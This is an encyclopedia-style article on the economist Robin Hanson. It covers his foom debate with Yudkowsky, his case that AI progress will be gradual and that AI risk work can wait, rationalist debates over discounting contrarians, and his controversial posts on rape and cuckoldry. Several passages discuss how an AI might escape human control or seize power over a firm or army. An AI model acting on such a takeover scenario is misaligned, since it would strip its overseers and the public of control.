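# Robin Hanson's contrarian reputation and the reception of his views on AI risk

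## Robin Hanson, his position on AI, and five explanations for its reception

Robin Hanson (born 1959) is an American economist and associate professor at George Mason University. He pioneered prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. In 2006 he started Overcoming Bias, a blog about error in human judgment. The rationalist community grew up around that blog and two later ones, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten). Its members try to reason by explicit methods, especially probability theory, and many of them worry about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control and does catastrophic harm. Hanson has argued since 2008 that AI is unlikely to seize power suddenly. He has a reputation as a contrarian, someone who often and willingly disagrees with a group's accepted view. In 2022 he complained that the people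 who discuss AI risk had stopped engaging with him, which may or may not have much to do with that reputation.

### Career

Hanson came to economics late. According to the autobiographical sketch in Midas Oracle's *Robin Hanson*, he began college in engineering and switched to physics "to really understand the equations". He then studied the philosophy of science at the University of Chicago, where he earned master's degrees in that field and in physics in 1984. He spent the next nine years in Silicon Valley working on artificial intelligence, Bayesian statistics and hypertext, at Lockheed, at NASA and on his own, and designed institutions as a hobby. Feeling stuck without credentials, he earned a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology in 1997. His thesis dealt in part with why disagreements persist.

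From 2001 to 2003, Hanson was a principal architect of the Policy Analysis Market, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA for betting on developments in the Middle East. The press took it for a market in terrorism, and senators denounced it. Hanson says the uproar tipped his 2005 tenure case at George Mason University in his favor, because his colleagues liked seeing senators attack him.

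George Mason University's biography page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists over ninety academic publications, 6,958 citations, and two books from Oxford University Press: *The Age of Em* (2016), about an economy of emulated human brains, and *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018, with Kevin Simler), about hidden motives in everyday life. From about 2006 until it closed in 2024, Hanson was a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the first academic centers to study AI risk. He was therefore affiliated with one of the field's own institutions for most of the period in question, although this does not show that anyone there answered his arguments.

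### How LessWrong left Overcoming Bias

Overcoming Bias began as a group blog with a few dozen contributors, but Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had co-founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to work on making advanced AI safe. He blogged at Overcoming Bias daily from August 2007 and recalls that it drew about a quarter of a million page views a month. In early 2009 he launched LessWrong, a site where readers could post and vote, and moved his old posts there as its first material. He had planned for Overcoming Bias to be the new site's front page and carry its best posts, but Hanson made it his personal blog instead.

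Midas Oracle, a blog about prediction markets, described this as a purge. Hanson replied there that Yudkowsky had asked to move his posts and had left by choice, to build a community. That account fits later events, since Overcoming Bias' *About* lists Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts against Hanson's view of AI, among the co-bloggers who joined in 2012. Still, the split had a lasting effect on readership, because the community and its discussion of AI grew up on Yudkowsky's site, while people visited Hanson's blog to read Hanson.

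### What Hanson holds about AI

Hanson expects AI to transform the economy. In *AI Risk, Again*, a March 2023 post, he wrote that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will probably begin to double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now, and that AI is the most likely cause. He disagrees with the AI risk community about how the change will arrive, and he explains his side most concisely in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a June 2022 post on Overcoming Bias.

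The post starts by treating AI like energy or transport. On this view, many competing firms sell systems of similar ability at similar prices, abilities rise no faster than customers can use them, and people deal with most problems as they appear. AI systems take over human roles one by one, as employees, suppliers or soldiers, and the harm they can do is mostly the harm those roles already permit. Competition limits such harm today because workers can leave a bad employer and every army faces other armies. Hanson sees no reason why machines in the same roles should weaken those limits, since people who deal with a clever AI will have their own AI advisers.

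He reasons about loss of control in the same way. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would notice and replace it. Hanson grants that an AI running a whole firm or army could do substantial damage before its owners cut it off, but owners already face the danger that managers or generals will take over what they were hired to run. Liability law and insurance protect bystanders. In the 2023 post, he roughly measures the problem in terms of "rents", the gains that leaders extract at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. He thinks people could tolerate rents two or four times as high from AI systems, as long as each venture remains a small part of the economy.

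The argument depends on that proviso, which fails if progress is lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. The extreme case is foom, a sudden, local jump in one AI system's abilities, through self-improvement, that lets it overpower everyone else. Hanson replies that single inventions vary greatly in size, but the variation evens out over a wide range of tasks, and "mental tasks" is a wider range than energy or transport. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he offered two kinds of data. Citations follow much the same distribution in every academic field, with the most cited papers taking a fairly small share of the total. In a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, the largest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. This evidence is indirect, since citations only loosely measure how much a discovery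 adds to what a machine can do, and Hanson himself has called the history of growth a "useful, if weak" guide to AI.

He argues that if progress is gradual, most work on controlling AI should wait, because engineers have usually learned to control a technology by studying concrete examples of it, and because money saved now will buy more research later. He compares early work on AI control to asking people in the year 1000 to found a field studying nuclear war. In 2019, before ChatGPT, he also thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. A much shorter timeline would undercut his advice to wait but would not affect his argument against foom.

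Hanson consistently accepted that some early work on AI risk was worthwhile. He told an audience in 2011 that somebody ought to be working on the chance that Yudkowsky was right, and he told AI Impacts that a dozen people could be fine. But he thought AI risk took up too much of the small supply of people willing to think seriously about the future. He also observed that many researchers had distanced themselves from foom yet still thought the work urgent, and he could not see what other reason they had for starting early.

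### The debate of 2008 and the book of 2013

Hanson had first argued this at length with Yudkowsky while they still shared a blog. The exchange began on November 12, 2008, and ran into December. Hanson wrote 27 posts, Yudkowsky wrote 25, and two guests, the economist James Miller and Shulman, wrote three between them. Hanson opened by asking what would convince an investor that a firm could improve its own tools in private until it could take over the world. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself would differ in kind from any such firm.

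An early exchange shows how closely Hanson and Yudkowsky read each other. Hanson had listed factors that decide how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead, and had called a dominant winner "unfriendly". Yudkowsky objected that he used the word to describe an AI's values, not its power, and questioned whether Hanson knew his position at all. Hanson apologized and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then accepted every factor on the list and proposed several more, many of which Hanson added. This is engagement in the strict sense of a reply that states an argument correctly and answers it, rather than a mention, an invitation or a compliment.

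They debated again, in person, in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. There, Yudkowsky called Hanson the strongest critic of a local intelligence explosion "by around an order of magnitude". The audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson 33 to 32 afterward, when many more people were undecided. Hanson gave the result little weight because, he said, contrarians usually "win" such debates.

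In 2013 MIRI published the whole exchange as a free book of more than 700 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, with a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky. MIRI's purpose depended on Yudkowsky's side of the debate, but it gave Hanson, its leading critic, half the posts and listed him first on the cover. Not all outside readers sided with MIRI. A post on the economics site Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would come gradually and in a decentralized way, and said the only surprise was how readily he granted that superintelligence was possible. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2013) judged Sotala's summary competent and fair, and recommended Yudkowsky's report as the more rigorous statement of his side.

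Hanson had as strong a claim to a full hearing in those years as anyone in the field, so the exchange is a good baseline for what came after. There was some friction. In December 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson had not read all the posts explaining his plans for a safe AI. In 2012 he wrote that Hanson relied on "one true analogy", to the industrial and farming revolutions, and Hanson replied that this did not describe his position well.

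The debate also shows that whether someone is a contrarian depends on the group he is compared with. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that Yudkowsky predicted growth far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would have estimated. Hanson's view was ordinary among those specialists and a dissenting one only among the readers of his own blog.

### Five explanations

The claim under test is that Hanson's reputation as a contrarian, built on cynical theories of motive and on posts that caused scandal, led rationalists to respect him but discount his views on AI, giving them less weight or attention because they were his. Yudkowsky gave a numerical example of one form of discounting near the end of the 2008 exchange. Suppose your arguments seem to you to favor a conclusion by 40 to 1, and you cut this to 4 to 1 because you know you are fallible. A listener who thinks you still trust yourself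 too much may cut it further, to 2 to 1. Starting from even odds, you end up 80 percent confident and the listener 67 percent, though neither of you has found a flaw in the reasoning.

In the same post Yudkowsky listed three grounds on which people justify a lasting disagreement: the other person's arguments are flawed, the other person has not taken mine into account, or the other person is biased about how far to trust himself. He added that creationists use all three against scientists. The grounds apply to Hanson's case too, but they leave out what happens when people never read an argument, or read it and prefer not to be seen with its author. A fuller list has five entries:

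1. Less weight. People know what Hanson thinks about AI, and it moves their own estimates less than the same opinion would from someone equally informed.
2. Less attention. People skip his arguments because his name is on them.
3. Costly association. People read him and may even agree, but citing him or appearing beside him would hurt their own standing.
4. Rejection on the merits. People who know the subject examined his arguments and found them wrong.
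5. Mutual neglect. Hanson stopped reading the field and the field stopped reading him, so that each side answers things the other no longer says.

Less weight, less attention and costly association run through reputation. The claim needs at least one of them to be true and to matter.

If readers said that Hanson's doubts tell them little because he doubts so much, that would be evidence that they give his views less weight. They might be right to do so if he would have dissented whatever the facts were. In a comment on the March 2023 post, one worried reader reported the opposite effect, feeling somewhat less worried because Hanson is "a pretty smart guy" and "isn't worried". But this is a single comment on Hanson's own blog, where readers are likely to trust him.

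Finding out whether Hanson's reputation reduces the attention he gets requires comparing him with others. If critics without his reputation made similar arguments at about the same time and drew long replies while he drew none, his reputation is a likely cause. A drop in replies soon after a scandal would also suggest this. Detailed answers to Hanson from leading figures would be evidence against it.

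When associating with someone is damaging, people seldom say they are avoiding him, but hosts may withdraw invitations and writers may use his ideas without naming him. Uptake, the use of an idea by others in their own reasoning, models or decisions, can happen with or without credit, so under this explanation Hanson's ideas should spread further than his name. If people still invite and cite him after the scandals, associating with him cannot be very damaging.

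Showing that people rejected Hanson's argument on its merits requires written replies that state it correctly and say where it fails. These replies are stronger evidence if the same people also reject the argument when someone else makes it. Yudkowsky's 25 posts meet this standard for the arguments of 2008, but they can't show how anyone received what Hanson later wrote about machine learning systems that did not exist in 2008.

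The best evidence of mutual neglect is what the two sides say about it themselves. Hanson admits in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that he has read "only a small fraction" of the recent work on AI risk. If neglect is the main cause, the two sides should start talking again whenever someone brings them together, and they should spend much of that conversation clarifying what each now believes. People should be reluctant to engage with him even when he addresses their current arguments directly if the cause is instead his reputation.

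Several of these explanations may be true, for different people or for the same person in different years. Silence alone doesn't show which ones apply, because someone who rejected Hanson's argument in 2008 had as little reason to answer it in 2022 as someone who had never read the post.

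## How Hanson became known as a contrarian, and how much weight a contrarian's word deserves

Hanson's colleagues thought of him as a contrarian before Overcoming Bias existed. In August 2005, having just won tenure at George Mason University, he explained how he had picked his next big project. He had emailed one-paragraph descriptions of ten options to friends, family and associates, and 56 of them had replied. He converted each reply into a score between zero and one for every option, then averaged the scores under four weightings. Each time, a book about disagreement came out just ahead of a book about idea futures, his early name for prediction markets, so he announced that he would write the book about disagreement. Bryan Caplan, an economist in the same department, retold this under the title *Contrarian like a conformist* (2005). The title is a fair description, though one commenter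 took it for an accusation. Hanson deferred to a crowd on a decision that most people regard as their own, which very few professors would do.

Tyler Cowen, another George Mason economist, quoted Caplan on Hanson in the 2007 book *Discover Your Inner Economist*. Caplan said that when an ordinary economist describes new research, he thinks "Eh, maybe" and forgets about it, but when Hanson does, he thinks "No way! Impossible!" and then thinks about the idea for years. Cowen later explained that he included the remark to tell readers that there was a lot to Hanson's ideas, even those that sounded crazy. A listener who reacts like Caplan is slow to believe Hanson but gives his ideas far more attention than those of other economists.

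Hanson complained about parts of Cowen's portrait, including the statement that he called the money people spend on medicine a waste, which he thought too strong. Cowen answered that Hanson's own web page of "wild ideas" contained the words "Medicine Useless". Hanson replied that he had claimed on the page that only five of its fourteen ideas were true, and that those two words linked to a sentence explaining that he meant a cut of about half. Both had a point, and the exchange suggests that Hanson's reputation grew because people remembered the unqualified headings he put over qualified claims.

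People who called Hanson a contrarian usually meant it kindly. Caplan replied "Robin Hanson!" when a writer for a student magazine asked him to suggest a smart, innovative contrarian to learn from over the summer, according to The Politic's *Robin Hanson, One [Futurist] to Rule Them All*. When the writer asked to visit, Hanson answered within eleven minutes and promised plenty of time to argue. Rationalists were friendly too. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, played on Hanson's reputation for being hard to beat in an argument when he began *CONSTANT VIGILANCE!* (2014) by announcing that he was about to do "something very dangerous", which was to disagree with Hanson.

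In *You May Be a Contrarian, but That Doesn't Necessarily Make You Correct*, an answer he wrote on Quora, Hanson accepts the label and counts himself among people who are "especially eager" to find ways that conventional wisdom could be wrong. He warns that this eagerness will lead such people to overestimate how often it is wrong. Contrarians like to point out that most people in some field aren't trying very hard to be accurate. Hanson agrees that this is often true, but says it helps a contrarian only if he tries substantially harder. People who care unusually strongly about accuracy will disagree with the crowd fairly often, but so will many people who don't, and the second group may be much larger.

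### Contrarian questions and conventional answers

Hanson had a theoretical reason for this caution. He had concluded from his research on disagreement that people are irrational to disagree knowingly. Once two people know each other's opinions, each should treat the other's as evidence, and someone who holds out needs good grounds for thinking that he weighs such evidence better than the other person does. According to Econlib's summary of one of his talks, he believes people who disagree with you are usually more right than you think.

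In *Prefer Contrarian Questions*, a post written while he was working on the brain emulations of *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggested how contrarians could enjoy defying authority with less loss of accuracy. They should disagree with authorities about which questions deserve study, but answer those questions using standard views, assumptions and methods. They should also take critics very seriously, even critics who have studied the topic far less than they have. He argued that academics cluster around recently published topics and prefer those that let them show off difficult methods, while popular writers prefer topics that are easy to explain and flatter their readers. Because these habits are well known, most people will concede after some discussion that a plausible topic might be important and neglected.

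A contrarian who follows this advice still has to believe that he cares unusually little about the rewards of working on fashionable topics. Hanson thinks most people who believe this are wrong, but the mistake does little harm, because a person's reasons for choosing a topic need not affect his conclusions about it. He gave his own work on brain emulations as an example. In *Contrarian on Questions*, a writer at the philosophy blog Daily Nous thought the advice described ordinary philosophical practice, in which students learn to look for words like "undoubtedly" and "of course" because they often mark claims that nobody has defended.

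The advice to defer on answers doesn't specify which authorities a contrarian should defer to. Hanson's position on AI follows it only if those authorities are economists. Few economists ask whether one machine could suddenly overpower the world, and he answers the question with standard economic ideas about competition, liability, and the usual spread in the size of inventions. But Yudkowsky and his colleagues had studied the question longer than anyone, and Hanson's answer was unconventional among them.

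He later described a second method, which comes closer to settling this. In *The Promise of Polymath LLMs*, a post about large language models, he observed that different fields have long held inconsistent beliefs on important topics, and that someone could learn a lot quickly by finding and resolving the contradictions. In a follow-up he recommended this to people as a way to be both contrarian and usually right. The consensus in any field is usually correct, so when two fields conflict, the contrarian only has to work out which one is wrong, and he thought this often isn't hard. The mistaken field will often refuse outside correction, so the contrarian can still be right where that field is wrong. Hanson credited the method with much of his own work, including prediction markets and both of his books.

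A reader asked Hanson how he knew that choosing between fields was easy, and what feedback would tell him if he had picked the wrong one. The objection is a good one, particularly for AI, where growth economics conflicts with theories of machine intelligence. Hanson had worked in both economics and AI, and he sided with economics. A person with Yudkowsky's interests could apply the same method and side with the theories of machine intelligence.

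### Signaling, and how it applies to Hanson

The other source of Hanson's reputation is his theory of motives. Cowen opened a 2018 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception*, with examples of the theory's conclusions: politics is not about policy, medicine is not about health, and laughter is not about jokes. In each case, Hanson thinks the activity's stated purpose explains people's behavior badly and signaling explains it better. Signaling means doing or saying something to show others a quality one has, such as loyalty or intelligence.

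In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Simler and Hanson infer that people give to charity partly to show friends, allies and possible mates that they are caring and have resources to spare. Donors say they give to help people in need, but most do little research, spread small gifts over several causes, give more readily when someone is watching, and seldom give anonymously. Donors who wanted only to help would find out which charities do the most good per dollar, give everything to the best one, and not care whether anybody knew. A gift is convincing because someone with nothing to spare can't easily afford to imitate it. Donors need not be aware of this motive. Simler and Hanson think people hide such motives from themselves because it is easier to persuade others of a noble motive if you believe in it yourself.

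A commenter on Hanson's blog had objected to this kind of reasoning years earlier, using art as the example. Even if people evolved to love art because it showed off their fitness, the commenter wrote, they may love it sincerely now, with no hidden aim. The objection weakens the charge of self-deception, but not the prediction that people will behave in ways that suit display better than their stated purpose.

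Contrarian opinions can be signals too, and Hanson has been as cynical about contrarians as about anyone. In *Prefer Contrarian Questions* he writes that people who defend authorities show that they will conform and gain status by association, while contrarians get to defy the powerful, bond with others who do the same, and hope for glory if their view eventually wins. In November 2008, the month the foom debate began, he told his readers that the pleasure of sharing with friends a belief that most people reject is "EVIL" and can poison the mind. Caplan quoted this on Econlib (2008) and asked whether Hanson should therefore stop holding Overcoming Bias meet-ups in cities around the world.

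A critic can therefore use Hanson's own theory to dismiss his doubts about AI, by saying that he disagrees with the rationalists because it makes him look independent and clever. But the theory also applies to the rationalists, who may have accepted Yudkowsky's view because it gained them friends and a cause. Both explanations could be true, and neither affects how an AI will behave. A motive bears on the truth of a claim only if it makes people more likely to assert the claim when it is false than when it is true.

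Calling Hanson a contrarian to explain why he isn't afraid of AI is a theory of bias, a kind of argument he had himself warned against. Econlib (2007) quoted him as saying that each side in a controversy feels a need for such theories to explain why the other side disagrees, since observers would otherwise wonder why they should choose between two groups of reasonable people. He thought that people were not critical enough of these theories, though he later offered one himself when he explained fear of AI as a kind of prejudice.

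### A contrarian among contrarians

Gus Docker interviewed Hanson for a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. In the interview, *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Docker noted that many people in Hanson's circles expected rapid progress in AI over the next thirty years, and asked whether it was fair to call Hanson "a contrarian among contrarians". Hanson's list of his media appearances, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, dates the interview to November 24, 2022.

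Hanson replied, without saying yes or no, that it is hard to judge opinion on a subject when one side is much louder than the other. His example was people who believe that the US government was behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. Such a believer has made the subject the center of his life and can cite endless details. The skeptic who debates him knows much less, thinks the theory doesn't sound right, and has other things to do. An audience may well conclude that the believer is better informed, although there are far more skeptics. Hanson sees the same pattern in many disputes between a few passionate advocates and a large, fairly indifferent public, and he put advocates of fast AI progress among the passionate few.

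Hanson thinks outsiders can judge advocates better when similar ones have appeared several times before. By his count, excitement about AI has surged about every thirty years since the 1910s, and each time people expected great changes soon. If earlier advocates were wrong five times, he said, the chance that the current ones are right is perhaps one in five at most, which might still be large enough to deserve attention. When Docker objected that people now have better data and think more clearly, Hanson replied that contrarians know that contrarians are usually wrong, and that every group of them gives a reason like this for being the exception.

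The comparison with conspiracy theorists is unkind, and it fits Hanson badly, since he had studied the subject for decades and was not an indifferent skeptic. The argument from past booms also has a weakness, because any technology that eventually arrives will have been forecast too early several times. The failed forecasts show that the forecasters were bad at timing, but they are little evidence about whether the technology is possible. Hanson's own timing was no better. Six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told Docker that the latest boom was probably past its peak.

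Still, Hanson had described his own position correctly. As in 2008, his view of sudden AI takeover was a dissenting one among rationalists but close to conventional almost everywhere else. His expectation that the economy will double every few months is unusual in any group. If contrarians are usually wrong, that counts against Hanson when he is compared with rationalists, but against the rationalists when both are compared with people in general.

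### What a habitual critic's objection is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a critic's reputation for disagreeing should matter when a reader knows only that the critic objected to a claim, not why. The odds that the claim is false after the objection equal the odds before it, multiplied by how likely the critic was to object if the claim is false and divided by how likely he was to object if it is true.

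A selective critic might object to 80 percent of false claims and 20 percent of true ones. His objection would be four times as likely when the claim is false, so a reader who started at even odds should move to 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance that the claim is false. A habitual critic might object to 95 percent of false claims and 80 percent of true ones. His objection would be only about 1.19 times as likely when the claim is false (0.95 divided by 0.80), so the same reader should move only from 50 to about 54 percent. The habitual critic catches more false claims, but his objections carry little information because he also objects to most true ones.

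The habitual critic accepts 20 percent of true claims and only 5 percent of false ones, so when he accepts a claim, the odds that it is true rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. The selective critic's agreement is equally strong evidence. If Hanson resembles the habitual critic, people learn very little from hearing that he disagrees again, but they should be impressed when he agrees.

It therefore matters whom Hanson habitually disagrees with. His reputation comes mainly from disputes with conventional opinion about medicine, voting, charity and much else, but he sides with conventional opinion on sudden AI takeover. Because he rarely accepts the views of the general public or other economists, his agreement with them here is informative, as in the example above. A rationalist who dismisses Hanson's doubts about foom because he doubts everything is using his record of disagreeing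 with conventional opinion to discount his disagreement with rationalists. That would be sound only if Hanson also rejected most of what rationalists believe, whether true or false, but he agrees with them on many subjects and taught them some of what they believe.

But Hanson may have sided with other economists because he thinks like an economist, in which case his agreement adds little evidence beyond their opinion. Also, too few people outside the community had considered foom carefully in 2008 to form a real conventional opinion that he could agree with.

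A contrarian also doesn't need to be right most of the time to be worth hearing. Hanson claimed that five of his fourteen wild ideas were true, a rate of about 36 percent. If, for illustration, a typical wild idea has a 5 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19, then raising those odds to 5 to 9 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 10, much stronger than the selective critic's 4. If Hanson's estimate of himself was accurate, his endorsement should have made readers think an idea much more likely to be true, though still probably false. A commenter on *Prefer Contrarian Questions* made a similar point using prediction markets, Hanson's favorite device. If you think an event has a 10 percent chance and the market price implies 1 percent, you should bet on it, even though you will probably lose.

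These numbers are invented, except for the five in fourteen, which is Hanson's opinion of his own ideas. Nobody has counted how often he objects to true claims and to false ones. People estimate this from the views of his they remember, which are likely to be the most startling.

### When an argument replaces its author

All of this applies to testimony, where the reader knows what Hanson thinks but not why. Yudkowsky explained why arguments should be judged differently in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a December 2007 post. He imagined a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener would sensibly believe the geologist and doubt the boy. But if both then produce full technical cases of equal quality, and the references check out, the geologist is at most slightly more credible.

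Yudkowsky derived this from the structure of the evidence. In his example, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs there is a 90 percent chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90 percent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the sidewalk slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Knowledge of the sprinkler "screens off" knowledge of the hour. Expert opinion works in a similar way: the truth of a claim gives rise to good arguments for it, and the arguments persuade the experts. For a listener who knows the arguments,

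P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

By Yudkowsky's own rule, a rationalist who has understood and checked an expert's argument should give no further weight to the expert's belief or reputation, good or bad. So a rationalist who has done this with Hanson's argument about the size of inventions should not mark it down because Hanson is a contrarian.

Yudkowsky noted two exceptions. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and some steps depend on intuitions that a listener cannot acquire without the same experience. Hanson thought these exceptions applied in nearly all cases. In the first comment under the post, he wrote that people rarely present a full technical case to an audience able to judge it, and that the arguments they do present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky called this "surely true",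 but still thought that people generally rely too much on authority when they could at least partly evaluate the arguments.

Hanson's case against foom is easier to discount because it depends on judgments that readers can't check as they would check algebra, such as whether the history of locomotives and the distribution of academic citations are good guides to machine intelligence. To the extent that readers must take these judgments on trust, it matters whether Hanson's judgment is usually good. Hanson described another problem on Quora. A clever person who is eager to find fault with an accepted view will find something plausible to say against it even when it is true, so a plausible objection from him is weaker evidence than the same objection from someone who came to it reluctantly. These are reasons to examine the doubtful steps closely, but they don't justify taking a fixed amount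 off the conclusion. They also apply just as well to Yudkowsky, whose case for foom rests on intuitions about minds that nobody had built.

Deciding what to read is harder, because a reader must do it before he knows the argument and has to rely mostly on the author's name and record. If he has an hour to read critics of foom, and thinks one disagrees selectively and another habitually, he will reasonably start with the first. He may never get to the second, and then he can't correct his estimate of that critic. A contrarian reputation can therefore reduce the attention Hanson gets even from people who follow Yudkowsky's rule perfectly, since the rule covers only arguments that they know.

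A reader who wants a verdict does best to consult whoever is right most often, but a habitual dissenter may be more useful for raising considerations the reader would not have thought of. This is presumably why Caplan spent years on ideas he had first thought impossible.

### Rationalist rules for weighing contrarians

Rationalists have discussed the problem at length, partly because they are contrarians themselves. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Contrarianism*, lists about thirty. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, from December 2009, Yudkowsky supposed that contrarian views tend to go together, so that someone who believes explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. He hoped to find a smaller group of contrarians who dissent because they reason well. He proposed polling ten thousand educated people on a long list of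 disputed claims, including a few whose answers he considered certain, such as atheism and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The opinions of people who got those few right would then be a guide to the rest.

Under this rule, Hanson's views on other subjects are legitimate evidence about his judgment on AI, and could count for him as easily as against him. But the test questions are hard to choose. One commenter asked how anyone who couldn't follow the mathematics could be certain of many-worlds when physicists who could follow it disagreed. Another observed that Yudkowsky, by publishing the questions, had encouraged people to adopt his answers to look rational. The test would then measure loyalty to the person who wrote it instead of judgment, and a critic of that person would probably do badly. Yudkowsky knew of no survey like the one he described.

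Hanson had suggested judging contrarians by outside indicators, such as the general kind of excuse they give for disagreeing with the establishment. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about this method and treated it as a fallback for cases where nobody can analyze the arguments themselves. He preferred to look at the arguments, saying that "meta should be spice, not meat". He made a partial exception for critics who can show that a field has ignored its own experiments for decades, and named Hanson's work on medical spending as an example. He said he could not make the same case for his own views on AI. In the same post, written a year after the foom debate, he credited "the little copy of Robin Hanson in my head" with the suspicion that he and his readers might only be signaling to fellow nonconformists.

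Alexander offered a theory of what attracts people to such views in *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism*, from September 2010. The newly rich buy showy things so that nobody will take them for poor. Nobody would make that mistake about families with old money, so they avoid showy things and end up dressing more like the poor. Alexander called this countersignaling and thought opinions follow the same pattern. An unsophisticated person says death is bad, a cleverer one points out its benefits, and a still cleverer one, who no longer needs to prove he could think of the benefits, agrees with the first that death is bad. Alexander called people at the last stage meta-contrarians and thought LessWrong was full of them. He listed several such sequences, including one that ran from alternative medicine through conventional medicine to "Robin Hanson", whose name could by then stand for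 a position that readers would recognize.

Alexander used the theory to advise people to distrust their own pleasure in holding a clever view, not to dismiss anyone. He wrote that a statement's place in such a sequence does not show whether it is true, and gave examples in which he thought the middle position was correct and others in which he preferred the last. His advice applies to Hanson when he enjoys being the one futurist who isn't alarmed, and also to a reader who enjoys seeing through Hanson.

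Wei Dai, a respected member of LessWrong, worried in April 2012 that the site had too few good contrarians. Dai knew of people with interesting ideas but too much confidence in them who had left after a few months of being voted down. Dai suggested protecting newcomers with a trial period or a separate section with looser norms, and most wanted disagreement on the community's core beliefs about rationality and the future of AI. One reader proposed asking Carl Shulman for a list of the best counterarguments instead, which would take less effort than recruiting critics. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, agreed that such a list would be far better than anything they were likely to get from the best contrarians they could find.

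That exchange shows how a community that values criticism can still have little use for critics, because members who trust a colleague to supply the strongest objections have less reason to read an outsider, whatever his reputation. The exchange was not aimed at Hanson, and the following year, with Muehlhauser still in charge, the institute published Hanson's side of the foom debate in full. Another reader of Wei Dai's post offered an explanation much like the one Hanson later gave Docker. People will argue for a fringe view they hold or against a mainstream view they reject, but hardly anyone bothers to argue against a fringe view, so a community with fringe beliefs should expect few good critics and should not take the shortage as a sign that it is right. By that explanation, Hanson was unusual in arguing against a fringe view.

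*Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, a 2024 LessWrong essay that names Hanson among its examples, makes a plainer case for discounting contrarians. It argues that contrarian views spread because they are fun to read and write about, while the dull literature reviews that support the ordinary view go unread, so people who follow blogs get an impression of most debates that favors the contrarians. The author had taken many such views seriously, including Hanson's on medicine, and reported that they did not hold up whenever he examined them closely.

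Discounting contrarians by their record requires a fair record. One commenter pointed out that a contrarian who is both articulate and right persuades people, so his view stops being contrarian, as happened with doubts about small psychology studies. A count of contrarian views at any one time will therefore leave out many of the successes. Another commenter thought contrarians were still worth hearing because they had sometimes been right on a large scale, and gave AI as the first example. He meant the people who had expected AI to matter soon. Hanson, by contrast, thought in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

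## The posts on sex and rape, and the talk cancelled in Munich

People outside the rationalist community are most likely to remember Hanson for the views in two blog posts about sex. In 2018 the Slate columnist Jordan Weissmann told readers that if they had ever heard of Hanson, there was a good chance it was because he "wrote something creepy". Neither post is about AI, but if people avoid Hanson to protect their reputations, these posts are the most likely reason. In 2020 a group in Munich cancelled a talk because of them.

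### "Gentle Silent Rape"

In 2009, as part of an argument about policy, Hanson compared rape with cuckoldry, in which a wife deceives her husband into raising another man's child. According to a commenter on *Truth is more realistic than fiction* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Hanson thought mandatory paternity tests would be efficient, since many fathers want a test but are reluctant to ask because of what the request would signal. He also wondered why the law punishes rape far more than cuckoldry. He argued that cuckoldry does more reproductive harm, so people should have inherited similarly strong feelings about it.

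Readers objected that what a husband doesn't know can't hurt him, while rape has direct physical effects and often leaves lasting trauma. In November 2010 Hanson answered with a hypothetical case meant to remove these differences. A man drugs a woman and rapes her while she is unconscious. She has no noticeable injury and no memory of it, and he tries to keep it secret. Hanson also made other circumstances equal, for instance by assuming that the rapist was not a stranger and that punishing the deceiving wife would not take money from her child. He predicted that most people would still want the law to punish the rape far more. A colleague attributed this to gender bias, and Hanson ended by asking readers for other explanations.

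Hanson had compared rape and cuckoldry only by how much harm they do. A reader of the original post distinguished between violating a contract and violating a person, and a commenter on Gelman's blog wrote that rape violates a woman's right to control her own body, which cuckoldry does not. Hanson's hypothetical removes the injury and the memory but not the violation. If people still condemn the rape severely, the simplest explanation is that they object to the violation itself, which requires no bias.

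His defenders are right on the narrower point that he was arguing that the law treats cuckoldry too lightly, and that his argument works only if rape is very bad. By December 1 he was complaining that almost all of the first 95 comments had ignored the words "gentle silent" and argued about ordinary rape. But he had chosen those words for his title, and people remembered the title, as they did with "Medicine Useless". In 2013 he added a warning that readers might find the post disturbing.

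Bloomberg columnist Noah Smith cited the post in a November 2014 column about bias against women in economics. He complained that Hanson had not retracted it and that other economists had not protested.

In 2025, Gelman objected to Hanson's method after reading about Gisèle Pelicot, a Frenchwoman whose husband drugged her for years and brought other men to rape her. He argued that the crime Hanson imagined does not exist, and that the phrase minimizes a real crime "by giving it impossible modifying qualifiers". One reader added that Pelicot had suffered terribly from the drugging alone, before she knew about the rapes. Another replied that philosophers use unrealistic cases all the time, such as the runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it, and Gelman said he had the same problem with that case.

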